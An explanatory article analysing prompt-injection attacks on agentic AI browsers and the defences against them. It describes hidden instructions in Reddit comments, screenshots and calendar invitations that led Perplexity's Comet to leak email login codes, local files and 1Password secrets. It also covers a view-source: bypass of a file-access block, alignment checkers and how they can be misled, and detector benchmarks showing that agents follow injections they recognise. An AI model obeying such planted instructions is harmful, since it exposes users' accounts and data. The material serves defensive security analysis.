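Chaikin and Sahib also want the browser to ask the user immediately before any action that affects security or privacy, whatever the assistant has planned. Their examples are sending an email and clicking past the warning that appears when a browser can't verify a site's encrypted connection. Posting a public reply is much like sending an email, so a browser with this rule should have asked the user before the assistant posted the email address and login code on Reddit. A user who had only asked for a summary would have had good reason to refuse. The browser could also have asked earlier, when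 the assistant tried to log in.

The October attack is harder to catch this way because the assistant opened two pages without submitting a form or sending a message. A browser that asked before opening every page would be slower than browsing by hand. The rule would cover this attack only if the browser treated the account page as sensitive or noticed personal data in a web address.

Google's Chrome restricts URLs written by a model to known, public ones, because they could otherwise carry private information to an attacker (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). This should block a URL containing a user's email without asking the user to confirm anything.

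Frequent prompts also lead users to approve actions by reflex, as Zenity Labs warns in a second *PerplexedBrowser* post, on an attack against the password manager 1Password. Prompts therefore need to be rare, and they also need to be clear. The prompt "Post this comment on Reddit?", with the text shown below it, would have exposed the August attack, but "Allow the assistant to continue?" might not have.

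### Keeping agentic browsing apart

Chaikin and Sahib also ask why a browser would need to open someone's email to summarise Reddit discussions. Their last proposal is to run summaries and other everyday features without agentic powers, and to make it impossible to enter the more powerful mode by accident. If Comet had worked this way, neither the August comment nor the October screenshot could have sent the assistant to another page.

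A browser can also separate the assistant's data from the user's by giving the assistant an isolated profile with its own cookies and logins. Gmail would then show the assistant a sign-in page even while the user's inbox is open in another window. This limits the damage if an injection succeeds after the user has deliberately asked the assistant to browse.

An assistant in an empty profile is much less convenient because it can't answer email or make a booking with the user's own accounts, which is much of the appeal of an agentic browser. Once the user signs in to Gmail there, the assistant can read the mail again, and so can an attacker who takes control of the assistant.

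| Proposal | Where it would break the August attack | October attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the request from the page | Before the assistant opens any other page | Covered if the browser also treats screenshot text as untrusted | The model may still obey the page |
| Check each action against the request | When the assistant tries to open Perplexity's account page | Covered at the same point | An attacker can try to fool the checker |
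| Ask the user before sensitive actions | At the login form or before the reply on Reddit | Probably not covered, because the assistant only opened pages | Users approve prompts without reading them |
| Summaries without agentic powers | Before the assistant opens any other page | Covered | No help once the user has asked the assistant to browse |
| An isolated profile | At the account page, which would show no email address | Covered in the same way | No help for accounts the user signs in to there |

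The table lists the two parts of the isolation proposal separately because they fail in different circumstances. The entries describe how each measure should work, and nobody appears to have tested the measures individually against Brave's two attacks.

### What Brave built

Brave released its own agentic feature, AI browsing, in December 2025, at first only in Nightly, its test version. The feature has been in every release channel since May 2026, but it is still experimental, and users have to turn it on in a page of advanced settings. In its announcement, Brave calls agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" and offers double its usual rewards to researchers who find security flaws in the feature.

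When a user switches AI browsing on, Brave creates a new profile that shares no cookies, logins or cached data with the ordinary one. The user has to start each session. Leo, Brave's regular assistant, can suggest browsing actions but can't start AI browsing without consent. The assistant works in an open tab, in a window that looks different from an ordinary one. The user can pause the session, and the assistant can't delete the record of what it did.

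An alignment checker reviews the assistant's actions before they run. It receives Brave's instructions, the user's request and the response of the model doing the task, but no raw text from the page, so text in a Reddit comment can't reach the checker directly. If the checker flags an action as not matching the request, Brave warns the user and asks for explicit permission.

Brave admits that an attacker can get around this. The checker reads what the task model writes, and the task model has read the page, so a comment on the page could instruct the task model to mislead the checker, for example by writing that it must confirm the user's identity before loading the rest of the thread. Chrome's equivalent, which Parker says was partly inspired by CaMeL, receives only metadata about the proposed action. An attacker therefore has fewer ways to mislead it, but it also has less information for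 judging the action. In both browsers, the model that chooses the actions still reads the page, which CaMeL does not allow.

Brave also blocks the assistant from some pages, including the browser's own settings, the Chrome Web Store, pages without HTTPS encryption, and sites that Google Safe Browsing flags as dangerous. But it doesn't ask for permission site by site, because it believes that repeated, uninformative prompts train people to ignore warnings. Instead, it prompts only for actions that the checker classifies as risky. This makes the checker more important, because the user may never be asked about a risky action that it misses.

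A Brave user who opened the Reddit thread from the August attack and asked Leo for an ordinary summary might get a bad one or, at worst, a suggested action they didn't want, but Leo couldn't go to Perplexity or Gmail on its own.

The attack gets further if the user starts AI browsing and asks for the summary there. The checker should flag the assistant's first attempt to leave the thread. Even if the checker failed, a new profile would contain nothing to steal, because Perplexity's account page would show no email address, Gmail would require a password, and Reddit would not accept a reply.

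Brave's help page says that the profile and its data persist after the user closes the window. A regular user might sign in to Gmail one week and Reddit the next, until the profile resembled an ordinary one. Once someone was signed in to all three sites in the attack, the isolation would no longer affect it. The list of blocked pages wouldn't affect it either, because every page in the attack was an ordinary HTTPS page. Whether the attack succeeded would depend on the models and, if the checker raised a warning, on the user. Brave's announcement doesn't say how often the checker catches an attack.

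### Perplexity's permission controls

Perplexity made some similar changes to Comet. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* (2025) quotes a 14 November 2025 post by chief executive Aravind Srinivas, who says Comet now asks permission before taking over a task or making a transaction, and clearly shows when the assistant is active. According to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*, users can browse for themselves, let Comet browse once, or let it act automatically whenever it finds an opportunity. The assistant also pauses for permission before logging in to a site or completing a purchase.

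A user who had chosen to browse for themselves should have been safe from the August attack. If the user had let Comet act, it was most likely to pause at the login form on Perplexity's address with a trailing dot, provided it recognised that requesting a code was part of logging in. The October attack involved no login or purchase, so it might not have triggered a pause.

The controls have another weakness. TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* reports that a user's permission for the assistant to click links and fill in forms lasts for the rest of the task. An injection usually arrives after the task has begun, so the user may have given permission before the assistant reads the attacker's instructions. It's also unclear how consistently Comet asks for permission. The AI Agent Index found no such request, though that finding may predate the update.

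### The calendar invitation and the block on local files

On 22 October 2025, the day after Brave published the screenshot attack, Zenity Labs reported that a calendar invitation could make Comet read files on the user's computer and send them to an attacker. The top of the invitation described an ordinary job interview. It also contained instructions for the assistant to accept the meeting through another website, placed below many empty lines where few people would scroll. That site redirected the assistant to a `file://` address, which displays folders on the user's computer, and described the next steps as a treasure hunt. The assistant found a file of credentials, read it, and sent the contents to the attacker by opening a web address that included them.

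Zenity Labs calls this a zero-click attack, though the user did have to ask Comet to accept the meeting, just as Brave's victim had to ask for a summary. The user didn't have to do anything else. In one version, Comet warned the user only after it had sent the data, and when the assistant worked in the background, it gave no warning.

On 3 November, Zenity Labs reported that an attacker could use the same kind of invitation to take over a 1Password account. Perplexity had announced a partnership with 1Password that September. In Zenity Labs' tests, the 1Password browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and signed the browser in to the user's vault automatically. The assistant opened the vault, revealed a password and sent it to the attacker. In a longer version of the attack, it changed the account's password and copied the secret key that 1Password requires on a new device.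 Two-factor authentication would have prevented the takeover but not the theft of individual passwords.

Perplexity responded to the attack on local files by adding a rule to Comet's code that stops the assistant from opening `file://` addresses, even when following instructions from a page. Users can still open them. Perplexity issued the rule on 23 January 2026, and Zenity Labs bypassed it within four days by putting `view-source:` at the start of the address. That prefix normally shows a page's source code, but here it opened the same folders through an address that no longer began with `file://`. Much like the trailing dot in Brave's August attack, it gave the address a second spelling that the software treated differently. Perplexity issued another patch, and Zenity Labs confirmed that it worked on 13 February, 114 days after reporting the attack. Zenity Labs made both attacks public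 in March.

In response to the 1Password attack, Perplexity improved its detection of injections, made the assistant stricter about asking for confirmation, and let users bar it from sites they choose. Zenity Labs considers the last of these the strongest, since barring the assistant from 1Password would have prevented the whole attack. But users have to list the sites themselves. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* notes that the block on local files is on by default, but Comet's site blocking and 1Password's new protections are not. One of 1Password's protections asks for confirmation in a pop-up that the assistant can't see, because an assistant that can click buttons might otherwise approve its own request.

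| Change to Comet | What enforces it | On by default | Likely effect on the August attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before logins and purchases (November 2025) | Apparently the model | Yes, as described | Might stop it at the login form |
| No access to local files (January and February 2026) | Code | Yes | None |
| Stricter confirmation of sensitive actions (February 2026) | The model | Yes, as described | Might stop it at the login form or the reply |
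| Sites the user has barred (February 2026) | Code | No | Stops it at Gmail if the user has listed Gmail |

Comet has only one fixed limit that protects every user, and it would not have affected the attack Brave disclosed. A user could stop that attack by blocking the assistant from Gmail, but would lose its help with email.

### Limits in code and their gaps

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, argues that "soft" guardrails, which tell a model what not to do, are mostly useless because a capable model will find a way around them. SC Media reports that, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, he urged companies to put "hard" boundaries in code instead. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits from the view that browsers' own defences are weak. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*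 reports that the company had announced $125 million in new funding that week. "Mostly useless" is too strong for defences that stop many attacks, but he is right that persuasive wording can't get around a rule in code.

The talk also showed that a rule in code can be too narrow. Bargury demonstrated a calendar invitation that took over an entire computer through Comet in about five seconds. SC Media attributes this to Comet's ability to read and write local files, and says that Perplexity has since fixed the flaw. Zenity's own account describes a different route, through localhost, the address a computer uses to reach programs running on itself. Comet opened pages belonging to Ollama and Open WebUI, two tools for running language models at home, and through them gave the attacker remote control of the machine. A block on `file://` addresses does not stop this, because local programs normally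 use ordinary web addresses. None of these accounts says whether Perplexity has closed the localhost route.

Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity got past Perplexity's block on local files twice. Zenity Labs' post documents only the `view-source:` bypass, so the second bypass may be more recent than the post, or Notebookcheck may have miscounted. The article also says Zenity defeated the mode in which Anthropic's Claude asks before acting, but it doesn't explain how.

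An allowlist of what the assistant may open is usually harder to evade than a blocklist. Perplexity blocked one form of local file address and had to extend the rule when Zenity Labs found another. Brave's restriction to HTTPS pages should exclude both forms. It should also exclude most programs on localhost, which rarely use encryption, unless Brave makes an exception for them.

Chrome applies the same idea to websites. In Parker's design, a model that never sees page content decides which sites are relevant to the user's task, and the browser confines the assistant to those sites. For a summary of a Reddit thread, the model should allow only Reddit, so the August attack would fail even if the user was signed in everywhere. This avoids the main drawback of an isolated profile, because the assistant keeps the user's logins for the sites it needs. Google first built a simpler version that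 doesn't distinguish between sites the assistant may only read and sites where it may also act.

SC Media judged Chrome the only browser that "came out looking good" at Black Hat. Zenity's researchers couldn't make its assistant access local files, and got it to open a malicious address only by giving it the address in pieces to reassemble. Google was the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw Zenity reported, while others said they couldn't reproduce some of them or didn't think they were worth fixing. Even so, the researchers made Chrome's assistant delete a user's servers on Amazon's cloud service.

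## Detecting hidden instructions: Perplexity's classifiers and their measured limits

A detector is a classifier that checks a page for injected instructions before the assistant acts on it. Unlike an alignment checker, which evaluates the actions the assistant attempts, a working detector could have stopped Brave's August attack at the Reddit thread. Perplexity described one detector in a November 2025 paper and two much smaller ones in an October 2026 paper. Both papers include detailed test results, which nobody seems to have published for Comet's other defences.

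### BrowseSafe, the first detector

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), written at Perplexity and Purdue University, presents the first detector. Its introduction describes a comment deep in a forum thread with instructions for the assistant to stop and take only certain steps when someone asks about the page. The example is very similar to Brave's comment.

In Perplexity's design, developers mark each of the assistant's tools that might return text written by strangers, such as those that read web pages, emails or calendar entries. When a marked tool returns something, the detector checks the raw content and ignores any summary written by another model, because an injection could have influenced the summary.

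The system splits long pages into pieces and checks them at the same time. If it flags any piece, it blocks the whole page and sends the assistant a notice instead. The notice leaves out the details of the attack so that the assistant can't follow the injected instructions while explaining the attack to the user. Because the system blocks whole pages, anyone could presumably stop Comet from summarising a thread on a site like Reddit by posting an obvious injection in it.

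Zhang and colleagues mainly report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of attacked pages that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really contain an attack. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. It stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a detector can't score well by flagging everything or by flagging only the most blatant attacks. BrowseSafe had a precision of 0.978 and a recall of 0.841, for an F1 of 0.904. The Decoder reported a "detection rate of 91 percent", but BrowseSafe's recall means it caught 84% of the attacks.

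The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 but took 23 to 36 seconds per page at its better settings. BrowseSafe took less than a second, which matters because a single task can involve dozens of pages.

Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of the detector without certain kinds of examples, then tested each version on the kind left out of its training. F1 was 0.935 on unfamiliar websites and 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack, but only 0.788 when the attacker put the instructions in an unfamiliar part of the page. The paper excludes attacks through images, although it appeared five weeks after Brave published the screenshot attack.

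Instructions hidden from readers tended to be easier for models to detect than visible ones. Across more than 20 models, average accuracy was about 87% for hidden text and 91% for HTML comments, but about 75% for instructions written into a visible paragraph. These averages give attacked and clean pages equal weight. Hidden text is itself a clue, while a well-written visible paragraph contains few signs of an attack.

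### Collecting injections from live websites

The attacks in BrowseSafe were synthetic, so a classifier that scored well on them might still miss real ones. *BrowseSafe++*, by researchers at Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, addresses this with a benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages. Each pair consists of an attacked page and an otherwise identical copy without the injection. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live website that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet's, read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The other 6,488 pairs reuse attacks from BrowseSafe.

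Perplexity started with about 603,000 pages that the agent's existing classifier had flagged. It added as many as 3,000 pages a day that matched any of 25 suspicious text patterns. Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) then judged each page twice, and the researchers kept it if at least four of the six verdicts were that it contained a real injection.

| Stage | Pages remaining |
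|---|---|
| Collect candidates | 1,152,315 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| Keep pages that win the vote | 58,036 |
| Replace names and other private details around the injection | 48,092 |
| Build the pairs and check them in four formats | 33,561 |
| Final checks | 32,187 |

This procedure excluded from the benchmark any attack that evaded both the existing classifier and the text patterns, or that received mostly "harmless" votes. A high score therefore shows that a detector can find the kinds of attack that Perplexity's systems and three leading models already detect. The benchmark may lack the attacks most likely to succeed against Comet.

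The benchmark covers the setting of the August attack fairly well. Its appendix counts 5,326 attacked pages from forums (14%) and 9,960 with the injection in a block of user-generated content (26%). These groups probably overlap, since the first is based on the type of website and the second on where the injection appears on the page. Only 586 pages (1.5%) have the injection in hidden text. No category matches a spoiler tag exactly, but the comment Brave used would probably have counted as user-generated content.

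The 26% is far above the 1.8% that Khodayari and colleagues found for comments in a public web archive, perhaps because Perplexity collected pages that its users' assistant had read. Neither figure gives the true share, because Perplexity's filters also affected what remained, but the higher figure suggests that comments are a common place for injections.

### The new detectors' results

The new detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, are two models with 0.8 billion parameters each. One reads a page's text and the other reads screenshots. Training on pairs of attacked and clean pages discourages them from learning shortcuts. If the attacked pages in a training set came mostly from forums and the clean ones from news sites, a detector could score well by recognising forums.

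During training, each detector gives the attacked page a score *a* and its clean copy a score *c*. Besides the usual penalty for a wrong label, it pays a penalty proportional to:

ln(1 + e^(0.5 − *a* + *c*))

The penalty is about 0.97 if the two pages score the same and about 0.01 if the attacked page scores 5 points higher. Because the pages are otherwise identical, the detector can reduce the penalty only by responding to the injection.

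At test time, the text detector scores the page in overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one) and uses the highest score. A comment halfway down a thousand-comment thread should therefore count as much as one at the top.

The table compares the text detector with several large models, which received written instructions for the task but no training on the benchmark. Half of the 18,350 test pages contained an attack.

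| Detector | F1 on HTML | False positives on HTML | F1 on Markdown | False positives on Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 93.26 | 7.40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 91.30 | 15.10% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (answered pages only) | 90.44 | 6.53% | 88.64 | 8.46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 88.96 | 21.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71% | 90.07 | 19.18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 84.89 | 3.77% |

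Claude Fable 5.1 looks better here than it would in use, because it refused to answer for 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. Counting a refusal as a flag lowers its F1 to 86.56 and raises its false-positive rate to 23.57%.

BrowseSafe-Guard's lead is large on HTML but only about two points over GPT-6 Astra on Markdown, which Zenity Labs says is one of the formats in which Comet passes pages to its model. The comparison also favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it trained on 29,500 pairs from the same collection. Zhang and colleagues admitted in 2025 that most of the models they tested would match or beat BrowseSafe after similar training. Still, as a small specialised model, BrowseSafe-Guard is much cheaper to run, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages against $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models.

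On screenshots, the second detector reached an F1 of 93.32 with 6.08% false positives. The best competitor, a small and inexpensive model called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached an F1 of 78.70 with 28.08% false positives. The researchers did not test the table's large models on screenshots, so it is unclear whether the specialised detector would beat them.

All of these are Perplexity's measurements of its own product. The university affiliations add little independence, since both lead researchers also list Perplexity as an employer, and Polley, the company's security lead, is an author of both papers. Trail of Bits did its audit before either detector existed. *Red Teaming BrowseSafe* (2025) seems to be the only public outside test of BrowseSafe. In it, Dror, Oxenberg and Suisa got 36% of their attacks past the detector, but they work for a company that sells competing protection and tested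 the detector in isolation. Nobody appears to have independently tested the new detectors yet.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

In the benchmark, every second page contains an attack. The web is nothing like that, and the difference changes what a flag means.

Perplexity doesn't say how many pages its agent read in total, so the rate of attacks has to be assumed. If 1 page in 1,000 contains an attack, then of 100,000 pages, 100 would contain an attack and 99,900 would be clean. When a test set has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages that the detector passes. On HTML, accuracy was 98.30% and the detector passed 98.65% of clean pages, so recall must have been about 98%.

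The detector would therefore catch about 98 of the 100 attacks, but it would also wrongly flag about 1,350 clean pages (1.35%). Only about one in 15 flagged pages would contain a real attack, and F1 would fall from 98.29 to about 13 even though the detector had not changed.

The next table repeats the calculation for other formats. The stricter settings use a second threshold that the researchers chose to reduce false alarms.

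| Detector and format | Attacks caught, out of 100 | Clean pages flagged, out of 99,900 | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 98 | 1,350 | 6.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML, stricter | 97 | 830 | 10.5% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 94 | 7,390 | 1.3% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown, stricter | 84 | 880 | 8.7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshots | 93 | 6,070 | 1.5% |
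| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 97 | 14,310 | 0.7% |

On Markdown, the stricter setting avoids about 6,500 false alarms but lets through ten more attacks. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Blocking a harmless recipe is a nuisance, but a user could lose their account if the classifier misses an attack. False alarms would be more of a nuisance if Comet showed a warning each time it flagged something, since nearly all the warnings would be wrong.

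Attacks may be much rarer than 1 in 1,000. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at roughly 1 in 100,000 web addresses. At that rate, the HTML detector would raise about 1,350 false alarms for each real attack. But attackers prefer pages with many readers, so the rate among pages people actually visit may be higher.

Perplexity's own collection also suggests that its existing classifier flags many harmless pages. The three models' vote confirmed 58,036 pages across both sources, so the models judged at most about 11% of the pages flagged by the classifier to contain a real injection. Some of the rejected pages may have been attacks that the models misjudged, but most were probably false alarms.

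Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline pages to a slower and more capable model. This could remove many false alarms with little extra computation, because the slower model would see only a small share of pages. They give no results for the combination.

### Following an injection after flagging it

The large models recognise most injections when asked to, but they may still follow those injections during a task. A browser maker may therefore need a separate detector.

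*BrowseSafe++* gave 15 models two tests on the same attacked pages. In one, the model had to say whether the page contained an injection. In the other, it had to complete a user's task using the page. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the injection in the detection test.

| Model | Attacked pages on which it both flagged and followed the injection |
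|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.83% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.97% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.59% |

The 74% result shows that during a task, these models often don't use their ability to recognise an attack. It doesn't show that flagging an injection makes a model more likely to follow it. The models flag most attacks, so most of the attacks they follow will be ones they can recognise.

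The percentages in the table also overstate the danger. The judge, another language model, counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, including a change of tone or format. The models were also told to finish the task without stopping for confirmation, an instruction a careful browser maker wouldn't give. Even so, the results are a good argument for a separate detector that can block a page, since the text on a blocked page can't influence the assistant.

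### Attacks that change after they fail

In a further test, the researchers ran seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks. Revised injections, with up to 64 attempts per task, succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of the seven agents at 30.66%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 65.23%. The other five were all above 78%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were not included, so the newest models may do better.

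Many of these successes only changed what the agent told the user. Attacks that had to change something else, such as by sending a message, succeeded less often against the two strongest agents (7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5). Brave's August attack was of the second kind, because the assistant had to request a code and post a reply.

The researchers put BrowseSafe-Guard, the text detector, in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the test.

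| Result | Agent alone | Agent with BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injections that succeeded | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Tasks attacked successfully within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Tasks attacked successfully within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| The same, for attacks that had to change something | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Ordinary tasks completed with no attack on the page | 97.85% | 91.21% |

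The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, close to its benchmark recall on Markdown, but revised attacks succeeded on most tasks. In 848 of the 862 successful attacks, the page got past the detector. The agent also failed about 9% of ordinary tasks with the protection, compared with 2% without it.

A stronger agent behind the same detector would probably have done better, since an attack would have to fool two systems that make different mistakes. The researchers didn't test that combination. The detector also raised the average number of attempts per task from about 10 to 17 (counting each failure as 64). This could put off a casual attacker, but someone who wants to plant a comment in a popular thread can easily make seven more attempts.

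A victim might not notice the attack, either. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the guarded agent also completed the user's task. A person who asked for a summary could receive a good one while the assistant sent their data elsewhere.

*Building Browser Agents* argues that detection makes attacks less likely but doesn't eliminate them, and that even minimal failure rates are unacceptable for an agent with access to email. Almost no security measure would meet that standard on its own, but it is a fair objection to relying on a detector alone. Perplexity doesn't claim to do so, and CIOL's *Perplexity Introduces BrowseSafe to Secure AI Browsing from Hidden Threats* describes scanning as one layer alongside restricted tools and requests for confirmation. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, proposes a design that only limits what an assistant can do once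 an injection has misled it, without trying to detect the injection.

### What this means for a repeat of Brave's attacks

The new text detector would probably catch Brave's original Reddit comment. The comment gave blunt orders to an AI system, as 96% of the injections in the benchmark do, and the detector finds about 94% of attacks in Markdown and 98% in HTML. But these are averages over all kinds of page, and the paper doesn't give separate results for forums or hidden text. Catching the original would also prove little, as would one clean retest, because a comment revised until it worked would have a much better chance of getting past the detector.

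The detector's only real chance to stop the attack would be at the Reddit thread, because Perplexity's account page, the login form and the email with the code were all genuine and contained no hidden instructions. If it missed the instructions in the thread, stopping the attack would depend on the assistant's own resistance, any alignment checker and the fixed limits on what the assistant may open.

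These figures can't be used to estimate how likely a Comet user is to lose an account. The tests used simulated workspaces and other companies' models, and *BrowseSafe++* doesn't say whether Comet runs the new detectors or what threshold it uses.

The October attack is harder to judge. The text detector would miss it, as would any filter that reads only page text. The screenshot detector caught about 93% of the attacks in its test, but the researchers made those screenshots from ordinary web pages and kept an attack screenshot only if Claude Sonnet 5 could confirm that the injection appeared in it. None of the benchmark's 18 ways of placing an injection uses faint text in a photograph.

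Perplexity's detector may nonetheless have learned to recognize such text, and Anthropic says that its classifiers for Claude for Chrome look for commands in manipulated images. A simple, direct test would be to draw the same instruction into a set of pictures at steadily lower contrast, and record where the detector stops flagging it and where the assistant stops following it. If the detector fails first, an attacker would use the contrasts between those two points.
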